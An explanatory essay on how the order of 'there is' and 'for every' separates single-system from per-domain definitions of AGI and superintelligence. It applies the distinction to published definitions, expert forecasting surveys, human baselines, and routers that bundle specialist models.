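# One AI system for every domain or a different one for each: what evaluations must show under each definition of general intelligence

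## What is the difference between one system for everything and a system for each thing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. Researchers and companies disagree about how well such a system has to do that work. One demanding standard requires AI to surpass human experts in every domain, where a domain is a class of tasks that people judge together, such as contract law or organic synthesis.

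That sentence can mean that a single AI system surpasses the experts in law, chemistry and every other field, or that each field has an AI system that surpasses its experts, possibly a different system each time. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives an example from the AI of its day, when one system could write a new bedtime story every night and another could beat any human at the board game Go, but no single system could do both. Neither system was general, even though together they covered both activities.

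The two meanings differ only in the order of two small phrases, "there is" and "for every".

### "There is" and "for every"

Both phrases are quantifiers, which express how many things a claim covers, as "some", "most" and "few" do. Aristotle studied arguments built on "all" and "some", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014) dates the modern treatment of quantifiers to 1879, when the German philosopher Gottlob Frege devised a formal language for them. Logicians now write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one".

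In symbols, "everyone has a mother" is ∀x ∃y Mother(y, x), which means that for every person x there is a person y who is the mother of x. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃y ∀x Mother(y, x), which means that there is a person who is the mother of everybody, herself included. Only the first statement is true. When "for every" comes first, the choice of y may depend on x, so each person can have a different mother, but when "there is" comes first, the same y must be the mother of every x.

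The order of quantifiers matters only when they are of different kinds. *The Order of Mixed Quantifiers*, a teaching note from the University of Washington, points out that "everyone likes everyone" is the same claim whichever "everyone" comes first. In a more extreme example from the note, "for every thing there is something identical to it" is a truth of logic, since each thing is identical to itself. The reversed sentence, "there is something to which every thing is identical", is true only in a world that contains exactly one object.

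Ordinary English often leaves the order of "some" and "every" open, which linguists call scope ambiguity. *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* gives the example "In this office somebody speaks every official language of the UNO." This could mean that one employee speaks all the languages, or that the office has a different person for each, such as an Arabic speaker and a Chinese speaker. The difference matters to a manager who can send only one person to a meeting that needs all the languages.

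"AI surpasses human experts in every domain" has the same ambiguity, but it is harder to notice because "AI" names a technology, like "medicine", rather than a countable thing. The sentence could mean that one system surpasses experts in every domain, or that for each domain there is some system that surpasses the experts in it. Readers assume whichever meaning they expect.

### The two definitions

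Let s be an AI system and d a domain, and let Beats(s, d) mean that s beats the human experts in d. The two readings are then as follows.

- Single-system definition: there is one AI system that, for every domain, beats the human experts of that domain. In symbols, ∃s ∀d Beats(s, d).
- Per-domain definition: for every domain there is some AI system, possibly a different one each time, that beats its human experts. In symbols, ∀d ∃s Beats(s, d).

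An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the world has three AI systems and three domains, and each number below is the share of contests a system wins against the best human expert in that domain. A system is "superhuman" in a domain if it wins more than half of its contests there.

| | Law | Chemistry | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| System B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
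| System C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The per-domain definition holds if each column has at least one score above 0.50. System A scores 0.90 in law, B scores 0.80 in chemistry, and all three systems pass in negotiation, where C scores highest at 0.70, so the definition holds.

A system meets the single-system definition if every number in its row is above 0.50. System A fails in chemistry, B in law, and C in both, so none of them meets it. All three are specialists, meaning they beat experts in only one or a few domains.

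The single-system claim does imply the per-domain claim, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose that the single-system claim is true, and call the system it promises s\*, so that s\* beats the experts of every domain.
2. Pick any domain d; s\* beats its experts, so some system does, and since d could have been any domain, the per-domain claim is true.

The converse does not hold, since in the table the per-domain claim is true and the single-system claim is false. Inferring "one for all" from "one for each" is a well-known error, which the Washington note calls the "quantifier switch" fallacy. News reports about AI systems that beat experts, each in a new field and each with a new system, invite this inference. Such reports could cover every field without any one system beating experts in all of them.

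The two claims can both be true. *when does quantifier order matter*, a University of Texas teaching page, gives an example in which both orders are true: everyone hates something, and there is one thing, flu, that everyone hates. Raising A's chemistry score from 0.40 to 0.55 would have the same effect in the table, because A would then pass in every domain and both definitions would hold. Raising B's chemistry score instead, by any amount, would not make both hold.

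A defender of the single-system claim has to name the system before a challenger names the domain, whereas a defender of the per-domain claim can choose the system afterward. The single-system claim is false if every system fails in at least one domain, even if different systems fail in different domains. Refuting the per-domain claim requires a single domain in which every system fails.

### Which humans?

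The numbers in the table are win rates against the best human expert, which is one way to interpret "beats the experts." The phrase has an implicit third quantifier, over people, because it doesn't specify which experts a system must beat.

Suppose five chemists sit a 100-point exam and score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 95, and the five working together score 98. A system that scores 75 beats the median chemist, who has 70, but loses to two of the five. A system that scores 96 beats every individual chemist but loses to the team. An announcement that AI "beats expert chemists" could be based on either result. When everyone is scored on a common scale like this one, a system that beats the best expert beats all of them. In head-to-head contests, it may beat the best expert but lose to a lower-ranked one whose style happens to trouble it.

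Who counts as an expert also matters, more for some comparisons than for others. If four students with scores below 50 join the five chemists, the median drops from 70 to 50 while the best score stays at 95. Counting weaker people as experts therefore makes it easy to inflate a claim about the median expert. The best expert may not have taken part at all, which is the main risk for a claim about the best expert.

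Writers on advanced AI have set the human bar almost everywhere along this range. The mathematician I. J. Good defined a machine that surpasses "any man however clever". *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes and refines that definition. Its grades include "weakly superhuman", for a machine that beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and "strongly superhuman", for one that beats all humans by a significant margin. Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework uses percentages: a system is "competent" if it outperforms half of the people in the comparison, "expert" at 90 percent, "virtuoso" at 99 percent and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone.

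*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, uses both ends of the range. It places AGI at roughly the level of the median human. It requires artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform, on virtually all tasks, collectives of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. A system could meet the AGI threshold in every domain and still perform worse than a good professional in each of them.

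The position of the quantifier over people also matters. "There is a system that beats every chemist" is a stronger claim than "every chemist loses to some system", because the second allows a different system for each chemist. If "beats experts" means beating each expert individually, then, with h for a human expert, the single-system definition is ∃s ∀d ∀h Beats(s, h, d) and the per-domain definition is ∀d ∃s ∀h Beats(s, h, d). Both require one system to beat all the experts in a given domain.

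Both definitions compare AI with different experts in each domain, such as lawyers in law and chemists in chemistry, even where the AI has to be a single system. This is a much harder test than outperforming any one person overall. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, observes that an individual can learn only a small subset of domains. He argues that a single agent with all the abilities of the machines of 2020 would already have beaten every individual person on average across all conceivable kinds of problem, though it might still have lost to the whole of humanity counted as one agent. A system that came second to the leading specialist in every field would beat each of those specialists everywhere outside their own field, but it would fail both definitions in every field if the comparison is with the best expert.

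In practice, an evaluator compares a system with a sample of people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with people at designing machine-learning experiments. It recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline. This baseline is stricter than the average recruit's performance, but the best of two or three recruits is probably still some way below the best researcher in the field. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) considers requiring a system to match the highest human score in a sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. It uses percentiles instead, and proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education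 rather than a sample of experts.

Averages of experts are also common. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, domain experts score about 70 percent on average, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). A model that scores 75 percent beats that average but may still score below the best experts. Romero and colleagues attribute part of the contradictory news about "human-level" AI to differences in the human samples, which often consist of the people who were easiest to recruit. For chemical and biological evaluations, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) therefore requires developers who use an expert baseline to report the number of participants, their fields of expertise, and their education or professional experience.

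### Domains, resources and the boundary of a system

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a formula with quantifiers is neither true nor false until someone specifies which things the variables range over and which things each predicate is true of. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) similarly concludes that claims of general intelligence are undefined, rather than false, until the claimant names a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a less technical version of this point about the phrase "better than the average human", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort. Besides the choice of humans, the two definitions need three things specified.

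Whether a definition is satisfied depends partly on the list of domains. Removing chemistry from the table would make system A satisfy the single-system definition, while adding a domain where all three systems lose would leave both definitions unsatisfied. A longer list can make either definition harder to satisfy but never easier, and with only one domain the two definitions are equivalent. How finely the list divides the work also matters, since A's 0.90 in law could be an average over contract law, where A excels, and tax law, where A loses. Some domains may not suit a test based on winning. Yudkowsky's example is tic-tac-toe, where a careful human can always force a draw. No machine can win more than half its games against such an opponent, so no system could satisfy a definition that required this. Yudkowsky avoids the problem by accepting optimal play as an alternative to superhuman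 play.

Majumdar's budget, meaning the resources allowed to each side, covers computing power, memory, training samples, time and the use of tools. Making one of these equal does not make the others equal. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and people the same 40 hours on one graphics processor and the same 120 hours of elapsed time, but did not count the text a model generated while thinking against its computing budget. But the human experts cost more money. An average run cost $9,123 with a human expert, salary included, and $282 with Opus 5.5. How far the model "beats" the expert depends on which of these budgets the evaluator holds equal.

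Tools make it harder to set a human standard for AI systems. Genewein and colleagues note that people become more capable as their technology improves, so a standard set relative to humans keeps rising. In the extreme case, humans with unlimited time could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit their imaginary team of experts to the technology of 2010. For actual tests, Burnell and colleagues say that the people in the baseline should have the same tools as the AI system.

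Lastly, the single-system definition needs a rule for what counts as one system. The per-domain definition depends on this much less, because the winners in law and chemistry need not be the same system. A modern AI product has a trained model and a harness, the software around the model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole, since the parts are often secret or hard to separate. They accept the awkward result that the same model looks more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator. Genewein and colleagues go further and allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. Under a rule that generous, someone could put A, B and C behind a selector, a procedure that picks which system handles each task, and present the bundle as one system with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70.

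## Which order do the definitions in use have?

Most published definitions of AGI and superintelligence describe a single system. They differ more in how many domains the system has to cover and which people it has to outperform. OpenAI's definition, one of the most widely quoted, is an exception because it refers to "systems" in the plural.

### OpenAI's plural

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" allows two readings. Each system could outperform humans at most such work, just as each of the "cars that run on diesel" runs on diesel. Or the systems could do so together, just as "companies that employ most of the town" may each employ only a few people. If "Most d" stands for "for most kinds of work d", the separate reading is ∃s Most d Beats(s, d) and the joint reading is Most d ∃s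 Beats(s, d).

Suppose an economy has ten kinds of work, all of equal value. One system beats humans at four of them, and another beats humans at a different four. Together they cover eight of the ten, which is enough for AGI on the joint reading. There is no AGI on the separate reading, because each system covers only four.

The word "most" also lets a system qualify despite weak domains. System A in the earlier table won in law and negotiation but failed the single-system definition because it lost in chemistry. If all three domains count equally, A wins in most of them and qualifies. But the Charter's definition refers to economically valuable work, so the result depends on how much each domain is worth. If chemistry makes up 60 percent of the value, law 30 percent and negotiation 10 percent, A covers 40 percent and fails. System B, which wins in chemistry and negotiation, covers 70 percent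 and qualifies.

Elsewhere the Charter treats AGI as one thing that somebody builds. OpenAI promises to assist any safety-conscious project that "comes close to building AGI before we do". This favors the separate reading but doesn't settle the matter, because one project could build a range of specialists. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This phrase is also plural and doesn't mention domains, and "generally" could mean either "across the board" or "usually".

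Paraphrases of the Charter often change its quantifiers. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a news report about the company's new principles, describes the Charter's AGI as a single intelligence that surpasses humans "in many aspects". This changes the plural to a singular and "most" to "many", which can be far less than half. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of predictions about AGI, keeps the plural and "most" but requires only performance "at or above human level", so a system that only equals people would pass.

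### Definitions of one system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually ...". This definition has the single-system order because the same intellect must exceed humans across the domains, though "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. It doesn't specify which humans, whereas Bostrom's 1998 paper required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

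In the 1998 paper, Bostrom would also count an ensemble of networked computers as a superintelligence, but not a company or the scientific community. Although these achieve things that no individual can, he argued that they are not intellects and that they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework rates one system at a time, on separate scales for performance and generality. Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates why the scales are independent by contrasting a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but could barely form a sentence. To count as a "Competent AGI", a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult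 on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. The framework takes the median separately for each task, so a Competent AGI may outperform different people on different tasks and need not outperform any particular person at everything.

Genewein and colleagues adopt "Competent AGI" as their definition of AGI. They require ASI to be superhuman in virtually all domains, and they explicitly exclude AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, because each is superhuman in only one. A definition that allowed a different system for each domain would count AlphaFold and AlphaGo as meeting the requirement in two domains.

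However, the exclusion covers such programs only individually, so it leaves open whether a large enough collection of them would count. A single ASI can consist of parallel instances, but these resemble the parallel instances of today's language models, not a collection of programs that each do one job. Genewein and colleagues make the human opponent very strong to avoid having to draw a precise line between individuals and collectives. The human side can use its best individual or a team of ideal size for each task, while the AI has to be the same system throughout.

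Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives a definition with a similar asymmetry, describing AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The definition covers a single system, but no one person can do all of those tasks. If a task counts when at least one person can do it, the system has to match lawyers at law and chemists at chemistry.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, avoid this by comparing one system with one person. They count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They reject a comparison with the combined knowledge and skills of all well-educated people, and describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

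"A Definition of AGI" also uses cognitive abilities as its domains instead of professions. It lists ten, including working memory, visual processing and speed, taken from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Only a score of 100 percent counts as AGI, so a system has to pass in every ability, but the paper also reports partial totals, such as 57 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.

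Meeting either this definition of AGI or OpenAI's does not guarantee meeting the other. A system with all the abilities of an educated adult might do worse than every tax lawyer at tax law and every chemist at chemistry, and so outperform nobody at their own job. A set of systems could also outperform humans at most paid work even if none of them had the ability to store new memories that Hendrycks and colleagues require. Aguilera Briones compares their definition with the Levels of AGI and a third definition, based on how efficiently a system learns, and concludes that the three are different quantities rather than estimates of the same one.

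### Metaculus's "unified" system

Since January 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus has had a question open on when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full wording, which contains four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass:

- a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which a program has to pass for a person in conversation
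- at least 90 percent on a Winograd schema challenge, which tests common sense with ambiguous pronouns
- the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages
- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the system has to learn to explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play

"For every" covers only four tasks here, and the human standard is low, but the question is much stricter about what counts as one system. It requires a "single unified software system". According to a note, the system should be "a single system applicable to many problems" and should "not simply be cobbled together" from parts that each specialize in tasks like these four. A chatbot, a mathematics program and a game-playing program might pass all four tests between them without resolving the question.

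The note suggests checking that a system is unified by asking it, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to report its progress and name the objects on the screen while it plays the game. A chatbot connected to a separate game program would fail if it had no access to what the game program was doing. The outcome still depends on judgment. The question can resolve on a confident and credible statement by the system's developers, and if people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

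Such a clause might exclude minds made of separable parts. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the inhabitants of one planet are packs of four or five animals. Each animal is about as clever as a wolf, but the members of a pack exchange thoughts through high-pitched sound and together form one person as intelligent as a human. An AI could also consist of parts that are intelligent only together. A critic raised this point against Hendrycks and colleagues, whose rules don't let a model use external tools to make up for a poor long-term memory. An AI that kept its memory in a detachable part would lose marks under those rules, even if the whole system remembered well.

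The objection is weaker against Metaculus's definition. Its clause concerns parts that specialize in particular tasks, and the animals in a pack don't specialize. The pack could also pass the suggested check, since it can talk about what it is doing. A mind with specialized parts would be a harder case, and the human mind may be one. As Musser notes, people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, so a strict reading of the clause could count the human brain as cobbled together. A more sensible reading would emphasize "simply" and exclude only collections whose parts don't share what they know.

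In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first weakly general system in September 2027 and the first "general" system, which must pass harder tests, in November 2030. Both dates are central estimates with wide ranges. Both forecasting questions require one unified system, so the gap of about three years reflects the difficulty of the tests, not the order of the quantifiers.

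### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers about two events that sound almost the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues.

One event was "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was "full automation of labor", when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' aggregate forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later.

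Surveys in other years also found a gap. In the 2022 survey, the forecast dates were 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation, 104 years apart. In the first survey, in 2016, they were about 45 and 120 years away.

Full automation of labor has the per-domain order. "For any occupation" comes before "machines", so the machines can differ from one occupation to the next, and nobody needs to have built them yet. The definition of high-level machine intelligence doesn't settle the order, because it uses a plural noun, "machines", as the Charter does. Neither order explains why the forecasts put full automation of labor 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence. A single machine that did every task would also cover every occupation, so a respondent who took high-level machine intelligence to mean a single system should expect full automation of labor at the same time or earlier.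 A respondent who assumed a different machine for each task should expect the two at about the same time, provided that occupations consist of tasks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives an economic explanation for the gap. Full automation of labor requires machines to be deployed as well as capable, and deployment takes longer. But the definition requires only that machines "could be built", and both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. The explanation works only if many respondents overlooked that instruction, which is possible because "full automation of labor" sounds like a prediction about people losing their jobs.

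Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They note that if the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the way the question was presented changed people's answers. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about full automation followed a series of questions about particular occupations. Thinking about real jobs one by one may remind people how many awkward duties each involves, whereas it is easy to imagine AI mastering "every task" at once.

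A framing effect is the most likely explanation, perhaps with some confusion about deployment. If so, the surveys show that wording can move expert forecasts by decades, but they do not show that the experts distinguished one system for every task from a separate system for each task. If the experts had consistently made that distinction, the dates would have been in the reverse order or about equal.

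The meaning of "high-level machine intelligence" has changed between surveys. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller used it for a machine intelligence that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2025 online edition of their report, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, gives an overall median of 2040 for a 50 percent chance. The 2047 date from Grace and colleagues is for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the two dates refer to different levels of ability.

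AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* of October 2025 still listed the results as "coming soon", and the 2026 review of AGI forecasts treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The dates are therefore too old to use as forecasts now, but the gap between them is still informative because both came from the same survey.

### Learning a task instead of doing it

All the definitions so far concern what systems can do. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning. Among other distinctions, it distinguishes a system that people can train for any task from one that can already perform many specified tasks.

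In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which they define by the ability to learn. SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills.

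This splits the "system" of the two definitions into a learner and the trained systems that come out of it. Let L(d, t) be the system that results when a learner L spends time t learning task d. For the tasks that humans can do, SAI requires

∃L ∀d ∃t Beats(L(d, t), d).

SAI's definition puts the learner before the task, so the same learner has to handle every task, but the trained system depends on the task and can differ each time. SAI thus has the single-system order for learners and the per-domain order for the trained systems that perform the tasks.

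A learner might surpass the best chemists after a week of training and the best lawyers after another week, but forget its chemistry while it studies law. If it could do the same for every other task, it would count as SAI. It would not meet the single-system definition, because it would never beat the experts in both fields at the same time. Its owner could meet the per-domain definition by training a separate copy for each field. Goldfeder and colleagues don't require the AI to master the whole range of human tasks at once. They doubt that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could match a specialist at either, and they want separate AIs for the two jobs.

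In the formula, "there is a time" comes after "for every task", so the time can differ between tasks and has no upper limit. A learner that needed a thousand years to surpass surgeons would qualify. Goldfeder and colleagues would no doubt rate it badly, since they measure speed, but they set no minimum speed. Yet they object to a similar assumption of unlimited time in the debate over whether human intelligence is general. LeCun argued that it is not, and Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that it is, because a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The same objection applies to SAI unless a single time limit T is set in advance for all tasks. The requirement would then be ∀d Beats(L(d, T), d) for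 a single learner L.

It is also unclear whether SAI requires a single learner. The SAI paper rejects a single model or architecture for everything and expects adaptation to need a hierarchy of diverse models. If those models form one learning system, the formula keeps its order. If each task can have its own learner, "for every task" comes before "there is a learner", and SAI becomes a per-domain definition that allows training time.

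Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the rival definitions fail for other reasons. They call the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, because it treats human cognition as general, and the Levels of AGI infeasible, because no system with finite resources could perform so well across so many tasks. They consider OpenAI's definition impossible to assess, because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing list of tasks. Their objection to OpenAI's definition also applies to SAI. Evaluators can measure speed of adaptation on one task at a time, but the definition covers any task humans can do, and a system that learns a hundred tasks quickly may learn the next one slowly or not at all.

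The table sets out the quantifiers of each definition.

| Definition | Systems | Domains | Humans | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | "systems" | most economically valuable work | unspecified | open |
| Bostrom, superintelligence (2014) | one intellect | virtually all | unspecified | single-system |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | one | most cognitive tasks | median skilled adult | single-system |
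| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | one, possibly a collective | virtually all | large expert groups | single-system |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | one | all ten abilities | a well-educated adult | single-system |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | one, unified | four tests | typical college-educated person | single-system |
| Grace and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence | "machines" | every task | human workers | open |
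| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labor | machines that could be built | every occupation | human workers | per-domain |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, SAI | one learner, many trained systems | any human task, plus other useful ones | unspecified | single-system for the learner, per-domain for the trained systems |

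## When does a collection of specialists count as one system?

Putting a selector in front of a set of specialists can apparently turn them into a single system, as it did with systems A, B and C in the earlier table. For three labeled domains, the selector could be a three-line program. If adding a selector always works, the two definitions differ only in whether the specialists are packaged together.

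The logic is sound for any finite list of domains. If each domain d has a system f(d) that beats its experts, these specialists can be combined into a bundle that receives each task labeled with its domain d and runs f(d). The bundle performs exactly as the chosen specialist does in each domain, so it beats the experts in all of them and meets the single-system definition. But this assumes that somebody knows which specialist to choose, and that every task belongs to one domain and arrives with the correct label.

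### What the selector has to do

Without those assumptions, the selector has four jobs:

- It has to recognize the domain from the task itself. A question about whether a company may sell a new compound could be mainly about law or mainly about chemistry.
- It has to choose a specialist that is good in that domain, which requires reliable test results for each specialist.
- It has to cost little, because its time and computing power count against the bundle's budget.
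- It has to handle tasks that span domains, by dividing them up, passing results from one specialist to the next and combining the answers.

Suppose a selector picks the right specialist for 95 percent of tasks. The right specialist beats the human expert 90 percent of the time, and a wrong one does so 20 percent of the time. The bundle's win rate is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865.

A perfect selector would give 90 percent, so the mistakes lower the result by only 3.5 points. If winning more than half of all tasks is enough, the bundle would still pass with a selector that was right only 43 percent of the time.

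The selector's mistakes matter more in longer projects. If a project has five independent steps and the bundle must succeed at all of them, it completes 0.865⁵, or about 48 percent, of such projects. With a perfect selector it would complete 0.90⁵, or about 59 percent, so the same mistakes lower the completion rate by almost 11 percentage points. For the bundle to complete more than half of the projects, the selector would have to be right about 95.8 percent of the time.

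These figures depend on the steps being independent. If all five steps belong to one domain and the selector chooses only once, the bundle completes about 56 percent of projects, because a correct first choice applies to every step.

An evaluator also needs the selector's accuracy in each domain separately, because a high overall accuracy can hide failure in one domain. If there are 20 equally common domains, and the selector always identifies 19 of them correctly and always misidentifies the last, it is still right 95 percent of the time, and the bundle still wins 86.5 percent of tasks overall. But the bundle wins only 20 percent of tasks in the last domain, so it fails the single-system definition.

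### How well real selectors work

Selectors for language models, usually called routers, are already in commercial use. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's GPT-5 as a product with real-time routing, so a product with a single name can be a collection of models. In its tests of routers on 33 models and 21 datasets, no model led in every domain, yet several recent routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did not reliably beat the best single model.

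Researchers compare routers with an "oracle" score, calculated after every model has answered, which counts a question as solved if at least one model got it right. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points, while the best configurations remained 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Expanding the training data to about 300,000 questions and using larger, fine-tuned encoders to represent the questions raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

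Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, explain why the oracle, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one, is a misleading target. Suppose two models each answer a different half of a set of questions correctly. The oracle scores 100 percent, but if nothing in a question indicates which model will get it right, no router can average more than 50 percent. In their test of eight small models on a sample from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best single model answered 60.7 percent of the questions correctly and the oracle 91.3 percent. The best router scored 2.3 points higher than the best single model, which closed about 7.5 percent of the gap to the oracle.

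Part of the gap between the oracle and a real selector is luck. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of ten models that each have a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 65 percent, but a selector that must choose one model beforehand has only a 10 percent chance. In practice, luck doesn't explain most of the gap. When Lu and colleagues used the majority result of ten answers from each model instead of a single answer, about 93 percent of the gap remained on the benchmark they checked.

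A bundle can run all ten models and keep an answer that passes, instead of choosing a model beforehand, if it has a reliable way to check answers that takes little compute, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. In Chen's example, this would raise the success rate from 10 to 65 percent but use ten times the compute. Choosing the right model should therefore be much less of an obstacle in formal mathematics than in negotiation, where nobody can check a result before using it.

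Despite these results, a bundle of specialists might still meet the two definitions, which require a win in every domain but not a perfect choice for every question. To win every domain, the selector may only need to identify which domain a question belongs to. Li and colleagues found that the best routers did almost as well as the simpler method of assigning each dataset to the model with the highest accuracy on it.

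*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 14 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Each model answered 294 questions twice, and Lee counted a question as correct only if the model was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right. Other models correctly answered 29 of the questions it missed, and a fixed table assigning one model to each of seven task types would recover 21 of those. The table Lee adopted, which also took language into account, got 262 questions right and cost $3.33 per run, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

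This is encouraging for bundling, but Lee built the table from the same questions used to score it, so the table would probably do worse on new questions. Each task type also came from a single source, which may have made the types easier to tell apart.

Such tests provide little evidence about performance on tasks that span domains. A drug patent dispute requires both chemistry and law, so a selector that picks only the chemistry specialist or only the law specialist will fail. An evaluator could treat every combination as a separate domain, but 100 domains form 4,950 pairs, and most pairs would have no dedicated specialist.

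### Why existence is not availability

The first step of the bundling argument is to choose, for each domain, a system that beats the experts. The per-domain definition guarantees that such a system exists but provides no way to find it. Computational complexity theory, which studies the resources that computations need, has an exact version of this problem.

An ordinary algorithm is *uniform*, which means that it works for inputs of every length. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n. A *non-uniform* method may use a different device for each length. The usual device is a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates that takes n bits and outputs yes or no. The class P/poly contains the problems that have a correct circuit for every length, where the number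 of gates is bounded by the same polynomial in n for all lengths.

*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) describes the same idea in terms of advice. An algorithm receives some extra information that can depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The order of the quantifiers is what separates the two classes:

- P: there is an algorithm that, for every length, solves the problem quickly.
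- P/poly: for every length, there is a small circuit that solves the problem.

Every problem in P is also in P/poly, because circuits can simulate the algorithm at each length. But P/poly also contains problems that no algorithm can solve at all. The best-known unsolvable problem is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for all programs. Williams (2011), in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, points out that an infinite collection of tiny programs can do it:

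1. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let a string of n ones stand for the question "Does program n halt?"
2. There is only one such string of each length, so the device for length n has to answer only one question about halting. It rejects every other string.
3. The answer to that question is either yes or no. If it is yes, use a circuit that accepts the string of ones, and if it is no, use a circuit that rejects everything.
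4. For each n, one of these two small circuits is correct, so a complete family of correct circuits exists.

Nobody can produce this family, because a procedure that found the right circuit for every n would solve the halting problem. P/poly includes the problem anyway, since its definition doesn't require anyone to find the circuits. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) notes that the class shrinks back to P if a single polynomial-time algorithm has to output them.

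In the comparison with AI, domains correspond to input lengths, specialists to circuits, and the selector to the procedure that finds the right circuit. The theorem itself doesn't apply to AI, because a real list of domains is finite and a programmer can write any finite table into a single program if somebody knows the entries. But its lesson still applies, because the claim "for every domain there is a system" can be true and useless.

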